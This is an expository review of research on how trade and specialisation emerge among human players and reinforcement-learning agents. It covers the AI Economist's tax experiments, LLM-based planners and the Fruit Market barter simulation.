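In all of these models, the program specifies that agents can transfer goods to one another. In *Exchange and Specialization as a Discovery Process* (a 2006 working paper, published in a journal in 2009), Crockett, Smith and Wilson did not tell human players that they could do this.

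Each player had a house and a field on a computer screen and divided ten seconds of production time between red and blue goods. Players then had 90 seconds to drag goods into houses and could talk in a chat room. They earned money for the combinations of goods in their own house. The instructions did not mention that players could also drag goods into another player's house.

There were two types of player. Working alone, one could earn 30 cents a period and the other 26. If both specialised in the good they were better suited to and traded at the equilibrium price, they could earn 90 and 80 cents. A player who specialised completely and found no partner earned nothing. A session lasted 40 periods, including rest breaks, and there were six sessions for each group size:

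| Group size | Groups that discovered exchange | Players specialising at the end | Share of the possible gain achieved at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 6 | 50% | almost 50% |
| 4 | 6 of 6 | 77% | about 50% |
| 8 | 6 of 6 | 22% | just over 20% |

The gain in the last column is measured from what the players could have earned alone. Larger groups were more likely to discover exchange, since one player could copy another, but groups of eight made poor use of it. Their players tried nearly every possible partner, and many gave up and went back to supporting themselves. In two of the groups of four, two players of the same type became regular partners, though they had much less to gain from each other than from players of a different type. Telling players in groups of four exactly what they could produce did not noticeably help.

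Two of the pairs that discovered exchange did so only in periods 18 and 19. In one of them, a player wondered in the chat whether the other could give away objects. The two players compared which colour each made faster, and in the next period both specialised completely.

Crockett and colleagues then started eight players as four pairs, merged them into two groups of four halfway through the session, and combined them into a single group for the last quarter. Two-thirds of the players earned at least twice what they could have earned alone, and all of these traded only with their original partner. Successful pairs often coached the newcomers. One of the six groups never got beyond self-sufficiency.

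These players had to decide for themselves whether to trade, which jobs to do, whom to trade with and on what terms. They often failed to specialise, despite having big advantages over the simulated agents, including language and a lifetime of buying things. One likely reason is that they had no public price. In Steiglitz and colleagues' economy, a miner can tell from the price whether farming would pay better, and can rely on the auction to find a seller. A villager had to find a suitable partner and trust that person to keep producing the other colour.

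None of the groups developed anything like a public market with competing offers. A shop would have solved the problem of finding a trading partner, but Howitt and Clower's agents had the idea of a shop from the start.

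## How does the AI Economist's economy work, and why do its agents specialise?

The players in Crockett and colleagues' virtual village had to discover that they could give goods away and then find a partner. The agents of the AI Economist start with even less knowledge, since they act at random before training, but their simulation includes a public market that matches them with trading partners. Some agents learn to build houses, and others learn to gather materials and sell them to the builders.

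Researchers at the business-software company Salesforce built the AI Economist to design taxes. Its main simulated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, has 4 or 10 agents and a planner, a separate learning program that sets their income tax (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, *The AI Economist*, 2022).

### Wood, stone and houses

The world is a grid of 25 by 25 cells for 4 agents, or 40 by 40 for 10. Wood and stone appear at random on certain cells, and an agent gathers a unit by stepping onto it. Each agent sees a square of 11 by 11 cells around itself. It can't walk through water, other agents or their houses.

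An agent with one unit of wood and one of stone can use them to build a house on the cell where it stands. It receives between 10 and 30 coins for the house. The exact number is the agent's build-skill, which stays the same for the whole run.

Agents don't live in the houses or buy them. The first version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) explains the coins as payment from a market outside the simulation. Demand in this market is unlimited, so an agent's hundredth house earns as many coins as its first. Agents can affect only the prices of wood and stone.

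A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years of 100 steps each. At every step, each agent chooses one of 50 actions. Four are moves, one is building, one is doing nothing, and 44 are orders to buy or sell.

### The order book

Each order is to buy or sell one unit of a material at a whole-number price from 0 to 10 coins. It stays open for up to 50 steps. An agent can have at most five open orders for each material and can't offer coins or materials it doesn't have.

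When a bid is at least as high as an ask, the program makes the trade at the price of the earlier order. For example, if one agent asks 3 coins for a stone and another asks 7, an agent that then bids 8 buys the cheaper stone for 3 coins.

The market is a double auction, the type of market where Gode and Sunder's random traders did so well. Agents can't bid more coins than they have, but they can still make bad deals. An agent with 100 coins could pay 20 for a pair of materials and build a house worth 11, so it has to learn to avoid such trades.

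Agents can trade from anywhere on the map, and the buyer receives the goods at once. This matters most in the Split-World layouts, where water separates a half with wood and stone from a half with only stone. Agents in the stone-only half can't reach the wood, but they can buy it.

Agents start with no coins, and only building creates them, so no agent can buy materials until one has obtained both kinds and built a house.

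### Coins minus labour

An agent's utility is

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

where C is the number of coins it holds, L is all the labour it has done so far, and η (eta) sets how quickly additional coins lose their value. The 2021 preprint, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, gives η as 0.23. It also lists the labour costs, which are 0.21 for a move, 0.21 for gathering, 0.05 for trading and 2.1 for building.

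Under this formula, one more coin adds about C^(−0.23) to utility, which is 0.35 for an agent with 100 coins and 0.20 for an agent with 1,000. The labour of building a house lowers utility by the same amount however rich the agent is, so the first agent needs about 6 coins to offset it and the second needs about 10.

Rich agents therefore have less reason to work, but good builders should keep working for much longer. Even if wood and stone were free, an agent that earns 11.3 coins per house would do best to stop building once it has around 1,500 coins, while one that earns 22.2 would do best to stop at around 28,000.

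### Learning to work at all

At each step, an agent's reward is the change in its utility. Walking and gathering lower utility immediately and benefit the agent only when it later builds or sells. To make these delayed gains count, Zheng and colleagues discount future rewards slowly, so that a reward 500 steps away still has 37% of its weight.

Untrained agents lose utility quickly. One that walked aimlessly for a whole run would lose 210 units. To make up for this, it would need about 745 coins, or the income from 66 houses at 11.3 coins each, before counting the labour of building them. An agent that stands still loses no utility, so agents that faced the full penalty for labour from the beginning could easily learn to do nothing.

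Zheng and colleagues therefore make the economy harder in stages:

1. For the first 50 million steps there are no taxes, and labour costs rise gradually to their full level.
2. For the next billion steps there are taxes. The highest rate the planner may set starts at 10% and rises to 100%.
3. Early in this second phase, training also forces the planner to set very random taxes, so that the agents learn to respond to many tax schedules. The planner becomes free to optimise only later. When Zheng and colleagues removed this randomness too quickly, the planner failed to improve, partly because it was responding to agents that still behaved badly.

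The agents must also keep some randomness in their behaviour. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible actions. It is zero if the agent always picks the same action and about 3.9 if all 50 are equally likely. Training maximises reward plus a small multiple of entropy, a method called entropy regularisation. An agent that has found one profitable routine therefore keeps trying other routes and prices.

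A single neural network controls all the agents. For each one, it takes in the agent's surroundings, holdings and build-skill, the open orders, recent prices and the tax rates. It also keeps a separate memory of each agent's past. Because these inputs and memories differ, agents can behave differently even though they share a network. Similarly, two people who both follow the rule "build if you are well paid for it, otherwise sell" might have different jobs. The network learns from 30 copies of the economy running in parallel.

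### Why some agents gather and others build

The build-skills follow a capped Pareto distribution, in which low values are common and high ones rare. In the 2020 version, the four agents earn 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house.

Suppose the weakest builder has one unit of wood and one of stone. It could build a house and receive 11.3 coins, while the best builder would receive 22.2 coins for building with the same materials. Ignoring labour, both gain if the weakest builder sells the pair to the best builder at any price between those two amounts. At 16 coins, the seller gets 4.7 more than it would by building, and the buyer makes a profit of 6.2.

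Labour lowers both ends of this range. The seller avoids the work of building, so it will accept less, and the buyer takes on that work, so it will pay less. If each agent has 100 coins, the utility formula gives these limits for a pair of materials:

| Coins per house | Prefers selling a pair to building if the price is above | Gains by buying a pair and building if the price is below |
|---|---|---|
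| 11.3 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| 13.3 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 16.5 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 22.2 | 16.2 | 15.8 |

The weakest and the best builder can now both gain from trade if a pair of one wood and one stone costs between 5.4 and 15.8 coins. If a pair costs 12 coins, or 6 each, the first three agents should sell and the fourth should buy. If it costs 9, the third agent should build too.

The price sorts agents into jobs in Gather-Trade-Build, as the price of food did for the farmers and miners in Steiglitz and colleagues' model. Steiglitz and colleagues wrote the rule that compared the two jobs, whereas the network in Gather-Trade-Build has to learn behaviour with a similar effect from its rewards.

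The best builder could gather its own materials, but this takes time. An agent that buys them needs about four steps per house: bidding for wood, bidding for stone, moving to a free cell and building. An agent that gathers has to walk to both materials first. This leaves it fewer steps for building, and the best builder loses more income this way than any other agent.

The trained agents behave much as this reasoning predicts. Zheng and colleagues report that in a sample run without taxes, the weakest builder collected only wood and the second weakest only stone. The best builder did almost nothing but build. The remaining agent built several houses early on, then switched to gathering and selling.

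The utility formula suggests why the third agent might switch. With 100 coins, it should sell a pair only for more than 10.6 coins. With 500 coins, it should sell for anything above about 8, because the labour of building matters more to it than the extra income. It may also have had few customers at first, because the other agents started with no coins.

In the sample run of the 2022 version, Zheng and colleagues found one builder and three gatherers. The builder did the most work and had the highest income and utility.

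### What the designers supplied and what the agents learned

Agents learn through training whether to work at all, where to go, what to collect, when to build and what prices to bid and ask, with no rule assigning any of them to be a builder or a gatherer. Their bids and asks determine the prices of wood and stone, within the limits of 0 and 10 coins.

The designers supplied the differences in skill that make the two jobs worthwhile, along with the coins, the recipe for a house and the order book. Agents can also differ in gathering skill, which is the chance of collecting a bonus unit, but Zheng and colleagues found that this didn't affect the agents' optimal behaviour.

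The designers also chose where the agents start. In the 2022 Open-Quadrant layout, the map has four connected areas. The weakest builders start in the area with only wood, the next weakest in the area with only stone, the third group in the area with both, and the best builders in the area with neither. The best builders therefore have to fetch or buy all the wood and stone they use, and the weakest have wood nearby that they can sell.

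Zheng and colleagues write that specialisation is "entirely due to heterogeneity in skill", but elsewhere in the paper they name access to resources as another main driver. The second account seems right for this layout. Skill probably also matters independently of location, since a similar division of labour was typical in the 2020 version, which assigned starting places at random.

The income gap also comes partly from how the simulation was calibrated. Zheng and colleagues adjusted the skills, the labour costs and η until incomes under US federal tax rates roughly matched the American distribution of 2018. They also chose skills and labour costs that would make agents choose strategically how to earn a living. The resulting inequality is useful for testing taxes, but it isn't evidence that markets produce inequality on their own.

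All six versions of the economy give the agents unequal build-skills, so their specialisation is weaker evidence of emergence than the specialisation in Duong's simulation, where any agent could grow any crop. If everyone earned the same amount per house, agents with spare wood could still trade with agents that had spare stone. But there would be no gap between 11.3 and 22.2 coins per house, which is the main reason for one agent to do most of the building.

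### Three objections to the design

Johanson and colleagues, who built Fruit Market, object that the AI Economist's environment gives its agents too much help for a study of how trade emerges.

Their first objection is that the currency is built in. Agents are rewarded for holding coins, so unlike the agents in Marimon and colleagues' model, they never have to discover that a token is worth accepting. This also makes selling easier to learn. A gatherer is rewarded as soon as it sells its wood, whereas in a barter economy it might first have to obtain another good and consume it.

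Johanson and colleagues also criticise the market because trade doesn't depend on location. Since the order book covers the whole map, wood can't be cheap in one region and expensive in another. Agents have no reason to gather at a marketplace, and none can earn a living by carrying goods between regions.

The order book also makes trade much easier to discover, because the buyer and seller don't have to meet or act at the same time. Suppose one agent has asked 5 coins for a unit of wood, and an untrained agent with 10 coins picks one of its 50 actions at random, each with equal probability. Six of those actions are bids for wood at 5 coins or more, so it has a 12% chance of completing the trade at the next step. The ask can stay open for 50 steps.

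The third objection is that the agents share a network. Once two agents have traded by chance, training makes every agent more likely to trade, so each has more potential partners. Agents with separate networks would each have to learn to trade on their own. A shared network also means the simulation can't answer some questions, such as whether early traders gain an advantage or whether one agent finds a niche that others miss.

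This objection doesn't show that the specialisation is an artefact, because each agent's reward depends on its own coins and labour, so the network isn't learning to maximise the group's income. But it is more accurate to say that one learner learned what to do at each skill level than that four learners each found a trade. Marimon and colleagues' simulation had a similar limitation, since all agents of a type shared one list of rules.

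Johanson and colleagues nevertheless call these choices reasonable for the AI Economist's purpose, which is to design taxes. An income tax requires income that the planner can measure, and coins provide it. The agents must also adapt whenever the planner changes the rates, so efficient training is valuable. Their ability to respond sensibly to taxes matters more here than whether they discover trade without help.

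Some later economic simulations build in even more of the structure. *EconGym*, a platform for testing AI methods on economic problems, has 11 built-in types of role, including households, firms, banks and governments. These let it cover a wider range of policy questions, but the designers set the division between them.

Ponse, Plaat and colleagues (2024), in *EconoJax*, rebuilt a version of the AI Economist's economy to run faster, because slow training makes it hard to do the many runs that such research needs. According to *JaxMARL-BC* (2026), EconoJax can train 100 agents in fifteen minutes, while the original program took several days. At that speed, it should be practical to test how much specialisation remains when all the agents have the same build-skill and start with equal access to wood and stone.

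## What did the AI Economist's tax experiments find?

The AI Economist's planner taxes incomes in Gather-Trade-Build to narrow the gap between the best builder and the agents that sell it wood and stone, while trying not to discourage too much work. In experiments, it did better than a leading formula from tax theory. Its designers argue that the formula does worse because it leaves out how a tax on one agent affects others through trade.

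### How the planner taxes the agents

At the start of each simulated year, the planner chooses a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, using any multiple of 5% from 0 to 100%. The rates are marginal, so each applies only to the part of an agent's income within its bracket. The cut-offs follow US federal brackets, with one coin standing for $1,000. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and shares it equally among all the agents.

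Suppose three gatherers earn 50 coins each and a builder earns 300. Under the 2018 US tax schedule, whose rates rise from 10% to 37%, each gatherer pays 6.9 coins and the builder pays 80.2. Everyone then receives an equal share of the tax, 25.2 coins. The gatherers finish with 68.3 coins each and the builder with 245.

This calculation assumes that nobody changes how much they work, but the agents learn to respond to taxes. The planner therefore has to find rates that work well once the agents have adapted, while the agents keep adapting to its latest rates. The planner can see what each agent owns and has earned, but not how skilled the agent is or how much it has worked. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tried taking everything and sharing it out, which made incomes almost perfectly equal, but the agents produced very little.

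### Two ways to score an economy

The planner needs a single number to maximise, and Zheng and colleagues train it on two alternatives.

One measure is equality times productivity. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, and productivity is the total number of coins the agents hold. In the example above, the Gini is 0.56 before tax, so the score is 0.44 × 450 = 200. Tax and redistribution lower the Gini to 0.39 and raise the score to 273. The tax would still raise the score if it reduced total income by a quarter, as long as the Gini stayed at 0.39.

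The other objective is an average of the agents' utilities, weighted inversely to income, so a gatherer with 50 coins counts six times as much as a builder with 300. Zheng and colleagues call this objective utilitarian, although a classical utilitarian would give everyone the same weight. Utility subtracts labour, so this score falls if agents have to work harder for the same coins, whereas equality times productivity does not account for effort.

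### The Saez formula

The experiments compare the planner with three other tax systems: no tax, the US schedule and a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Saez's formula weighs two effects of raising the marginal rate at a given income. Everyone who earns more than that amount pays more tax, which the government can redistribute. But people who earn about that amount keep less of each additional coin, so they may work less. The best rate is

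rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the average weight the government gives to people above that income, scaled so that the average for the whole population is 1. The number a is large when many people earn about that much and few earn more. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly people respond to tax. If e is 1, a 1% fall in the share of income people keep reduces what they earn by about 1%.

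For example, if G is 0.2 and a is 2, an elasticity e of 0.87 gives a rate of 31%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 12%. The more people respond to a tax, the lower it should be. G and a come directly from the distribution of incomes and the government's goals, but e has to be estimated.

Zheng and colleagues first tested their planner in a one-step economy where Saez's assumptions hold. Each of 100 agents chooses how many hours to work, and no agent's choice affects another's income. Over five random seeds, the planner learned by trial and error nearly the same tax schedule as Saez's formula gives, with no statistically significant difference in welfare.

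### The gains over Saez

On Gather-Trade-Build's open map with four agents, the planner beat the Saez formula by 8% on income-weighted utility and 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. These figures are averages over ten seeds. On the maps divided in two by water, Zheng and colleagues used five seeds, and the planner again had the highest average scores.

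The gains in income-weighted utility seem the fairer comparison, because Saez's formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities, not equality times productivity. The US tax schedule often beat Saez's formula on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents.

With four agents on the open map, the planner sets its highest tax rates on incomes between about 39 and 160 coins, with low rates on either side. In contrast, the US rates rise with income and the Saez rates mostly fall. Under the planner's taxes, 46% more wealth passed from the best builder to the other agents than under the alternatives.

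### How a tax on the builder reaches the gatherers

A tax on the best builder also affects the agents that sell to it. In the previous section's example, a builder with 500 coins needs to gain about 9.2 coins to make up for the labour of buying materials and building a house. It receives 22.2 coins per house, so without tax it can pay up to 13 coins for one wood and one stone.

At a marginal tax rate of 40%, the agent keeps 70% of any additional income, because it gets back a quarter of its own tax as one of four agents. It needs a profit of 13.1 coins before tax to keep 9.2, so it can pay only about 9 coins for the materials. At a marginal rate of 80%, it would not build even if the materials were free.

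Zheng and colleagues observed this kind of effect in the trained economy. As the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone. The average price of materials fell, and the two weakest builders' incomes also fell, although they earned far too little to pay that rate.

The formula assumes that each agent responds to its own tax rate independently, so it has no term for this loss. Zheng and colleagues first estimated the elasticity in the usual way, by comparing total income under different flat taxes, and got about 0.87. They then ran the formula with a range of elasticities, using three seeds for each, and found that about 3 gave the best results. Because of the missing term, Saez's formula works best here when it taxes much more lightly than it would with the estimated elasticity.

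Zheng and colleagues attribute much of this mismatch to interactions between agents. That is plausible, partly because the estimate uses total income. A builder's payment to a gatherer doesn't change that total, so the estimate misses income that a tax shifts away from gatherers. But the formula also assumes a single tax period, while these agents can plan across ten. Running the same comparison without trade would show how much of the gap trade explains.

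Taxes also affected how far agents specialised. In the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues found that under Saez taxes, gatherers collected less and the best builder collected more of its own materials, which reduced income from building. Under the planner's taxes, the builder bought more from the gatherers, so more of its income went to them through trade.

### Shifting income between years

The agents also learned to lower their tax bills by alternating between years of high and low income, which works when marginal rates fall as income rises. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 160 coins a year and 20% on anything above that. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 160 coins in tax. If it earns 320 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 112.

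An agent's income is the change in its coins over the year, so it can shift income between years by buying materials in one and building with them in the next. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming, as distinct from tax evasion, which is impossible here because the planner sees all income. Agents gamed both the Saez taxes and the planner's taxes, but not the US schedule, where rates rise with income and uneven incomes are therefore taxed more. The planner lost revenue to gaming but still collected more than the other systems.

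### The 2020 version and the test with people

The first version of the AI Economist reported a larger gain over Saez, 16% on equality times productivity. Compared with no tax, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. But Zheng and colleagues used an estimated elasticity for Saez in that version and searched for the elasticity that worked best in the later one, so the later figure of 12% is the better guide to how the two methods compare.

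In 2020 the researchers also tested their taxes on people. Groups of four US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played a five-minute version of the game for real money. Each group played under all four tax systems in random order. The researchers replaced the planner, which adjusted rates every year, with one fixed schedule from the simulations that they called Camelback. They divided the bracket cut-offs by three because people produced less than the trained agents.

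Camelback did about as well as Saez on equality times productivity and significantly better than no tax. On income-weighted welfare, it significantly beat all three alternatives. These results come from the 111 games left after the researchers excluded 14 in which players produced very little, often because of connection problems.

The test shows that a tax schedule learned from simulated agents can work reasonably well for people in a similar game. It provides little evidence about the planner's advantage in a trading economy, because the players could not trade. The researchers had tried several trading interfaces and found none usable enough. The players also blocked each other's access to wood and stone, which the trained agents did not do. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the lack of trade partly caused this behavior.

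### Does the planner need to watch the economy?

In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) retrained the planner in Gather-Trade-Build with all its observations replaced by a row of ones. Over three seeds, it performed just as well. They conclude that fixed tax rates are enough in this economy, and that training a neural network to turn economic data into rates makes the problem needlessly complicated.

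This result weakens the idea that the planner succeeds by reacting to events. Its network has a memory, so it could still have changed the rates on a fixed timetable, but it could not have responded to a shortage of stone or a rise in inequality. The result does not undermine the planner's gains over the Saez formula, since a fixed tax schedule can be better than the one the formula produces.

Gasztowtt and colleagues also compared planning methods in three simpler environments without trade. A basic trial-and-error method, which usually repeats the best policy found so far and occasionally tries another at random, roughly matched the AI Economist's method in two environments and did worse in the third. Language models that proposed policies directly needed far fewer attempts. In an apple-harvesting game, GPT-4o mini settled on a policy after about 36,000 steps of evaluation, compared with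 984,000 for the AI Economist's method, and scored slightly higher.

Other researchers have reused the simulation without testing the tax results. In *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching*, for example, Dizaji (2024) added votes on how to spend the tax revenue and let agents build together if they learned a shared language. Dizaji calls the findings tentative.

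### Language models as workers and planners

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced both the agents and the planner with a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its economy has 100 workers whose skills follow US census data. Each worker has a written biography, such as an entrepreneur who dislikes high taxes, and chooses how many hours to work. The planner reads a summary of past results and proposes changes to the tax rates.

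The paper's abstract reports higher welfare under the AI planner's taxes than under Saez taxes, but its main comparisons show the opposite. With the seven US brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over US rates, while the schedule labelled Saez raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also produced higher welfare than the planner's in a simpler version with three brackets.

However, the seven-bracket comparison does not clearly show that Saez's formula is better. Karten and colleagues could not estimate a single elasticity there, so they started from the language model's schedule, tried small changes and kept the best. This search should do at least as well as its starting point. The result shows that the language model's schedule could be improved, but not that the formula alone would have produced a better one.

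In another experiment, the workers elected the planner. With three workers, two repeatedly voted each other into office and left the third with about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with the quality of the winner's taxes.

*TaxAgent* (2025), which also uses a language model as the planner, reports a better social outcome than Saez and two other tax systems. Such results depend heavily on how the researchers apply Saez's formula, as the AI Economist's choice of elasticity shows. The LLM Economist cannot test the AI Economist's explanation for its advantage because its workers do not trade, a limitation Karten and colleagues leave to future work.

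### Could a government use these taxes?

Zheng and colleagues, who designed the AI Economist, write that their results are not ready for real-world policy. A follow-up paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), describes itself as a proof of concept. *A Real World AI Economist?* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the designers' conditions for practical use, which include calibration against real data, and added, "I suppose I am skeptical".

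The method is easier to defend than the particular tax rates. Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices* points out that the models governments use to assess tax changes capture people's reactions poorly, and that simulations with learning agents might help. A tax model could miss a reaction such as the fall in gatherers' incomes.

But a simulation can include only the reactions its designers make possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on agents having no responses beyond the simulated actions. Agents in Gather-Trade-Build cannot hide income, move abroad or train for a better job. If real taxpayers did any of these on a large scale, the planner's schedule could lose its advantage over Saez.

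## Can learning agents discover barter for themselves?

The AI Economist's agents learn to trade with the help of built-in coins, a map-wide order book and a shared network. Johanson and colleagues built Fruit Market without any of these. Its agents barter fruit for fruit with whoever is nearby, and each has a separate network that learns only from its own experience. They learned to trade when the program carried out the swap after two offers matched, but not when they had to hand over the fruit themselves.

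### Farmers that prefer the other fruit

Five apple farmers and five banana farmers walk around a grid of apple and banana trees for 1,000 steps. Any farmer can pick either fruit by standing on a tree, and each successful harvest yields two pieces. An apple farmer always succeeds at an apple tree but has only a 5% chance per step at a banana tree. It earns 1 point of reward for eating an apple and 8 for a banana. For banana farmers, the harvest chances and rewards are reversed. A picked tree takes 50 steps to bear fruit again.

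Farmers also lose 0.25 points for each tile they walk and 1 point for each step they spend in one of the map's rings of water. A farmer that has not eaten for 30 steps goes hungry and loses 1 point per step until it eats.

An apple farmer can wait at banana trees, where each step brings a 5% chance of two bananas worth 8 points each, or 0.8 points per step on average. It can also pick two apples in a single step and, if it finds a partner that will trade one for one, eat two bananas worth 16 points in total. Trading is clearly better, but a new agent hasn't yet learned to trade.

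Johanson and colleagues trained 16 agents, eight of each type, and drew ten of them at random for each run. Each agent trained for about 800 million steps, or 800,000 runs. It saw the part of the map in front of it, its own fruit and hunger, and any offers made nearby.

### Eighteen possible offers

An agent can offer one to three pieces of one fruit for one to three pieces of the other, which makes 18 possible offers. Each offer is a single action, and a separate action cancels the current offer. An offer stays open while the agent walks around.

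When two agents within four tiles of each other have compatible offers, the program swaps the fruit. Offers are compatible if each side gives at least as much as the other asks for. For example, if an apple farmer offers two apples for one banana and a banana farmer offers one banana for one apple, the program swaps one apple for one banana, the smallest amounts that satisfy both.

If several partners are available, the agent with the most generous offer trades first. An apple farmer can therefore get ahead of its rivals by offering two apples where they offer one. Because it will often still give up only one, it risks little by trying a new price.

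The agents' tastes do not determine the price. An apple farmer gains from any trade in which it gives up fewer than eight apples per banana, and a banana farmer gains from any in which it gives up fewer than eight bananas per apple. Both therefore benefit at any price between 1/8 and 8 bananas per apple. The 18 offers cover only prices from 1/3 to 3, so any of these trades leaves both sides better off than eating their own fruit.

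### Plentiful fruit becomes cheap

Trade appeared early in training and settled at about 250 swaps per run. Apple farmers came to pick mostly apples and eat mostly bananas, and banana farmers did the opposite. Trade also emerged when partners had to stand on adjacent tiles, though it took longer.

With equal numbers of apple and banana trees, the most common trade was first one apple for one banana, then two for two, then three apples for two bananas, and finally three for three. The final exchange rate was the same as the first, but each trade moved three times as much fruit.

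Johanson and colleagues trained another population in a world with twice as many apple trees. The price there settled at two bananas for three apples, or 0.67 bananas per apple. Banana farmers, which eat the apples, gained most from the extra trees. They earned just under 2,000 points per run from apples, while apple farmers earned just over 1,000 from bananas.

The agents could have gone on trading one for one, since every available price benefited both sides. No rule connects the price to the number of trees, so the fall in price is emergent. It is less clear whether the price fell far enough. If farmers had sold twice as many apples for the same number of bananas, supply would have equalled demand at 0.5 bananas per apple, which was also an available price. Johanson and colleagues were looking for the price to move in the right direction, and did not expect their agents to reach a calculated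 equilibrium.

### Where supply and demand worked, and where they did not

To test this more widely, Johanson and colleagues varied the number of apple trees from a fifth to five times the usual level, then did the same with banana trees. They trained a new population for each setting. Apples became more expensive when apple trees were scarce and cheaper when they were plentiful. More banana trees generally raised the price of apples, and apple farmers responded by picking slightly more.

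Production responded only weakly to price. Apple farmers had little reason to leave an apple on a tree, because even at a low price they could trade it for enough banana to justify a short walk. When bananas were extremely scarce, apple farmers ate almost all of their apples instead of selling them.

The researchers checked this explanation by adding a fixed trading post that always bought and sold at a set price. When they also raised the penalty for walking from 0.25 to 1 point per tile, agents picked more apples at each higher price, which is the textbook supply response. Without the trading post, agents that faced this penalty hardly traded. The post's fixed location and price seem to have helped them learn.

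The trading post also strongly influenced prices elsewhere. While it stood among the trees, agents used its price even when trading with each other. When Johanson and colleagues moved it far outside the orchard, most trades returned to a one-for-one rate.

The results matched textbook economics least when Johanson and colleagues changed the reward for eating apples. Changing it for all agents changed the price of apples but barely affected production. Raising it only for banana farmers affected neither price nor production. The researchers had expected banana farmers to outbid one another for apples, because an apple could then be worth 40 points to a banana farmer and a banana only 1.

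That result may be less of a failure than it looks, because banana farmers were already trading nearly all their bananas for apples. Wanting apples more would not give them more bananas to trade, so an auctioneer would have had little reason to raise the price of apples unless the farmers could pick many more bananas. This does not explain why the price fell when Johanson and colleagues made apples less rewarding to banana farmers.

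### Regional prices and merchants

On the maps described so far, both kinds of tree grow everywhere. Johanson and colleagues also built a map with three regions. About nine in ten trees on the left bear apples, about nine in ten on the right bear bananas, and the middle has roughly equal numbers of each. Two apple farmers and two banana farmers live in each region.

Prices depended on the walls between the regions. Without walls, agents traded one apple for one banana across the whole map. Walls eight tiles thick prevented any trade between regions, and an apple cost a third of a banana on the left, one banana in the middle and three on the right. Walls one tile thick stopped agents from walking through but let them trade across. Most trade then took place at the walls, where an apple cost about two-thirds of a banana on the left and one and a half bananas on the right.

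Middle farmers earned the most in the world with thin walls, because only they could reach both neighbouring markets. They still sold only fruit they had picked. To see how much their position was worth, Johanson and colleagues removed trees from the middle region:

| Trees left in the middle region | Average reward of middle farmers | Middle farmers that bought fruit to resell |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,797 | 0 of 8 |
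| 75% | 1,562 | 0 of 8 |
| 50% | 1,065 | 0 of 8 |
| 25% | 973 | 4 of 8, and one more late in training |
| 10% | 709 | 6 of 8 |

With a quarter of the trees, an apple farmer in the middle could trade two apples on the right for three bananas, then trade one of those bananas on the left for three apples. It would then have one more apple than it started with and two bananas to eat. Reselling also explains why the middle farmers lost only about 9% of their reward when the number of trees fell from half to a quarter.

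This is hard for an agent to learn because each purchase looks like a mistake at first. The apple farmer gives up a banana worth 8 points for three apples that it could eat for only 3 points. The deal pays off only because three apples sell for the equivalent of 4.5 bananas, worth 36 points, on the other side of the region.

The two apple farmers that became merchants early earned an average of 945 points per run, 22% more than the other two. One of those other two began reselling late in training, and the early merchants earned 26% more than the one that never did. The two banana merchants earned 1,237 points, 32% more than the other banana farmers.

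These comparisons come from one trained population, so the merchants might simply have been better learners. But they picked less fruit than the others, and the early apple merchants bought just over half of the apples they obtained. Trade had therefore replaced some of their farming.

The merchants are stronger evidence of emergent specialisation than the farmers. An apple farmer is 20 times as likely as a banana farmer to succeed at an apple tree on any step, so its choice of apples is not very surprising. The four apple farmers in the middle had the same skills, tastes and home region, yet some became merchants and others did not. Steiglitz and colleagues had to program their speculators, whereas these agents became merchants without being programmed to, after other agents' trading had created a price gap. However, the designers did supply the walls and the shortage of trees.

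Merchants never appeared without walls. When the middle had only a tenth of the usual trees, apples sold at very different prices on the left and right, but agents could walk to either side and pick fruit there. Even the lowest-earning group averaged 843 points, slightly more than the 830 that merchants averaged in the equivalent world with walls, so these agents may not have gained anything by becoming merchants.

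### Why hunger helps agents discover trade

When Johanson and colleagues removed the penalty for going hungry, almost no trade emerged and the agents' total reward fell. Trained agents hardly ever go hungry, so the penalty matters mainly at the start of training, before they have discovered trade.

Johanson and colleagues suggest two reasons why agents may fail to learn to barter. Once an agent learns that eating earns reward, it eats fruit as soon as it picks it, so it has nothing to trade when it happens to try an offer. An apple farmer may also spend its time waiting for the bananas it prefers, and so have few apples to sell. Hunger counteracts both habits by giving the farmer a reason to pick apples, which it can get reliably, and to carry a few spares.

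To separate these reasons, the researchers removed hunger again and also made it impossible for farmers to pick their preferred fruit, so apple farmers could pick only apples. Trade still emerged, which should not have happened if eating too quickly were the whole problem. But it emerged later than with hunger, after about 30 million steps in which agents carried almost no fruit. Eating too quickly and picking the preferred fruit therefore both seem to hinder trade.

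When walking carried no penalty, agents traded but barely adjusted production to the price. When they lost 1 point per tile walked, as in the trading-post experiment, trade largely disappeared unless the post was present.

### Two agents have to explore at once

An agent can discover that bananas are tasty by eating one, but it can't discover trade alone, because another agent has to take a complementary action at about the same time. Researchers call this a joint-exploration problem.

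*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if agents explore independently, the chance that they try a particular combination of actions is the product of their separate chances. If each of two agents does its half of a swap on 1% of steps, both halves happen on the same step only 0.01% of the time. The agents' networks therefore have few examples of good combinations to learn from and may estimate their value badly.

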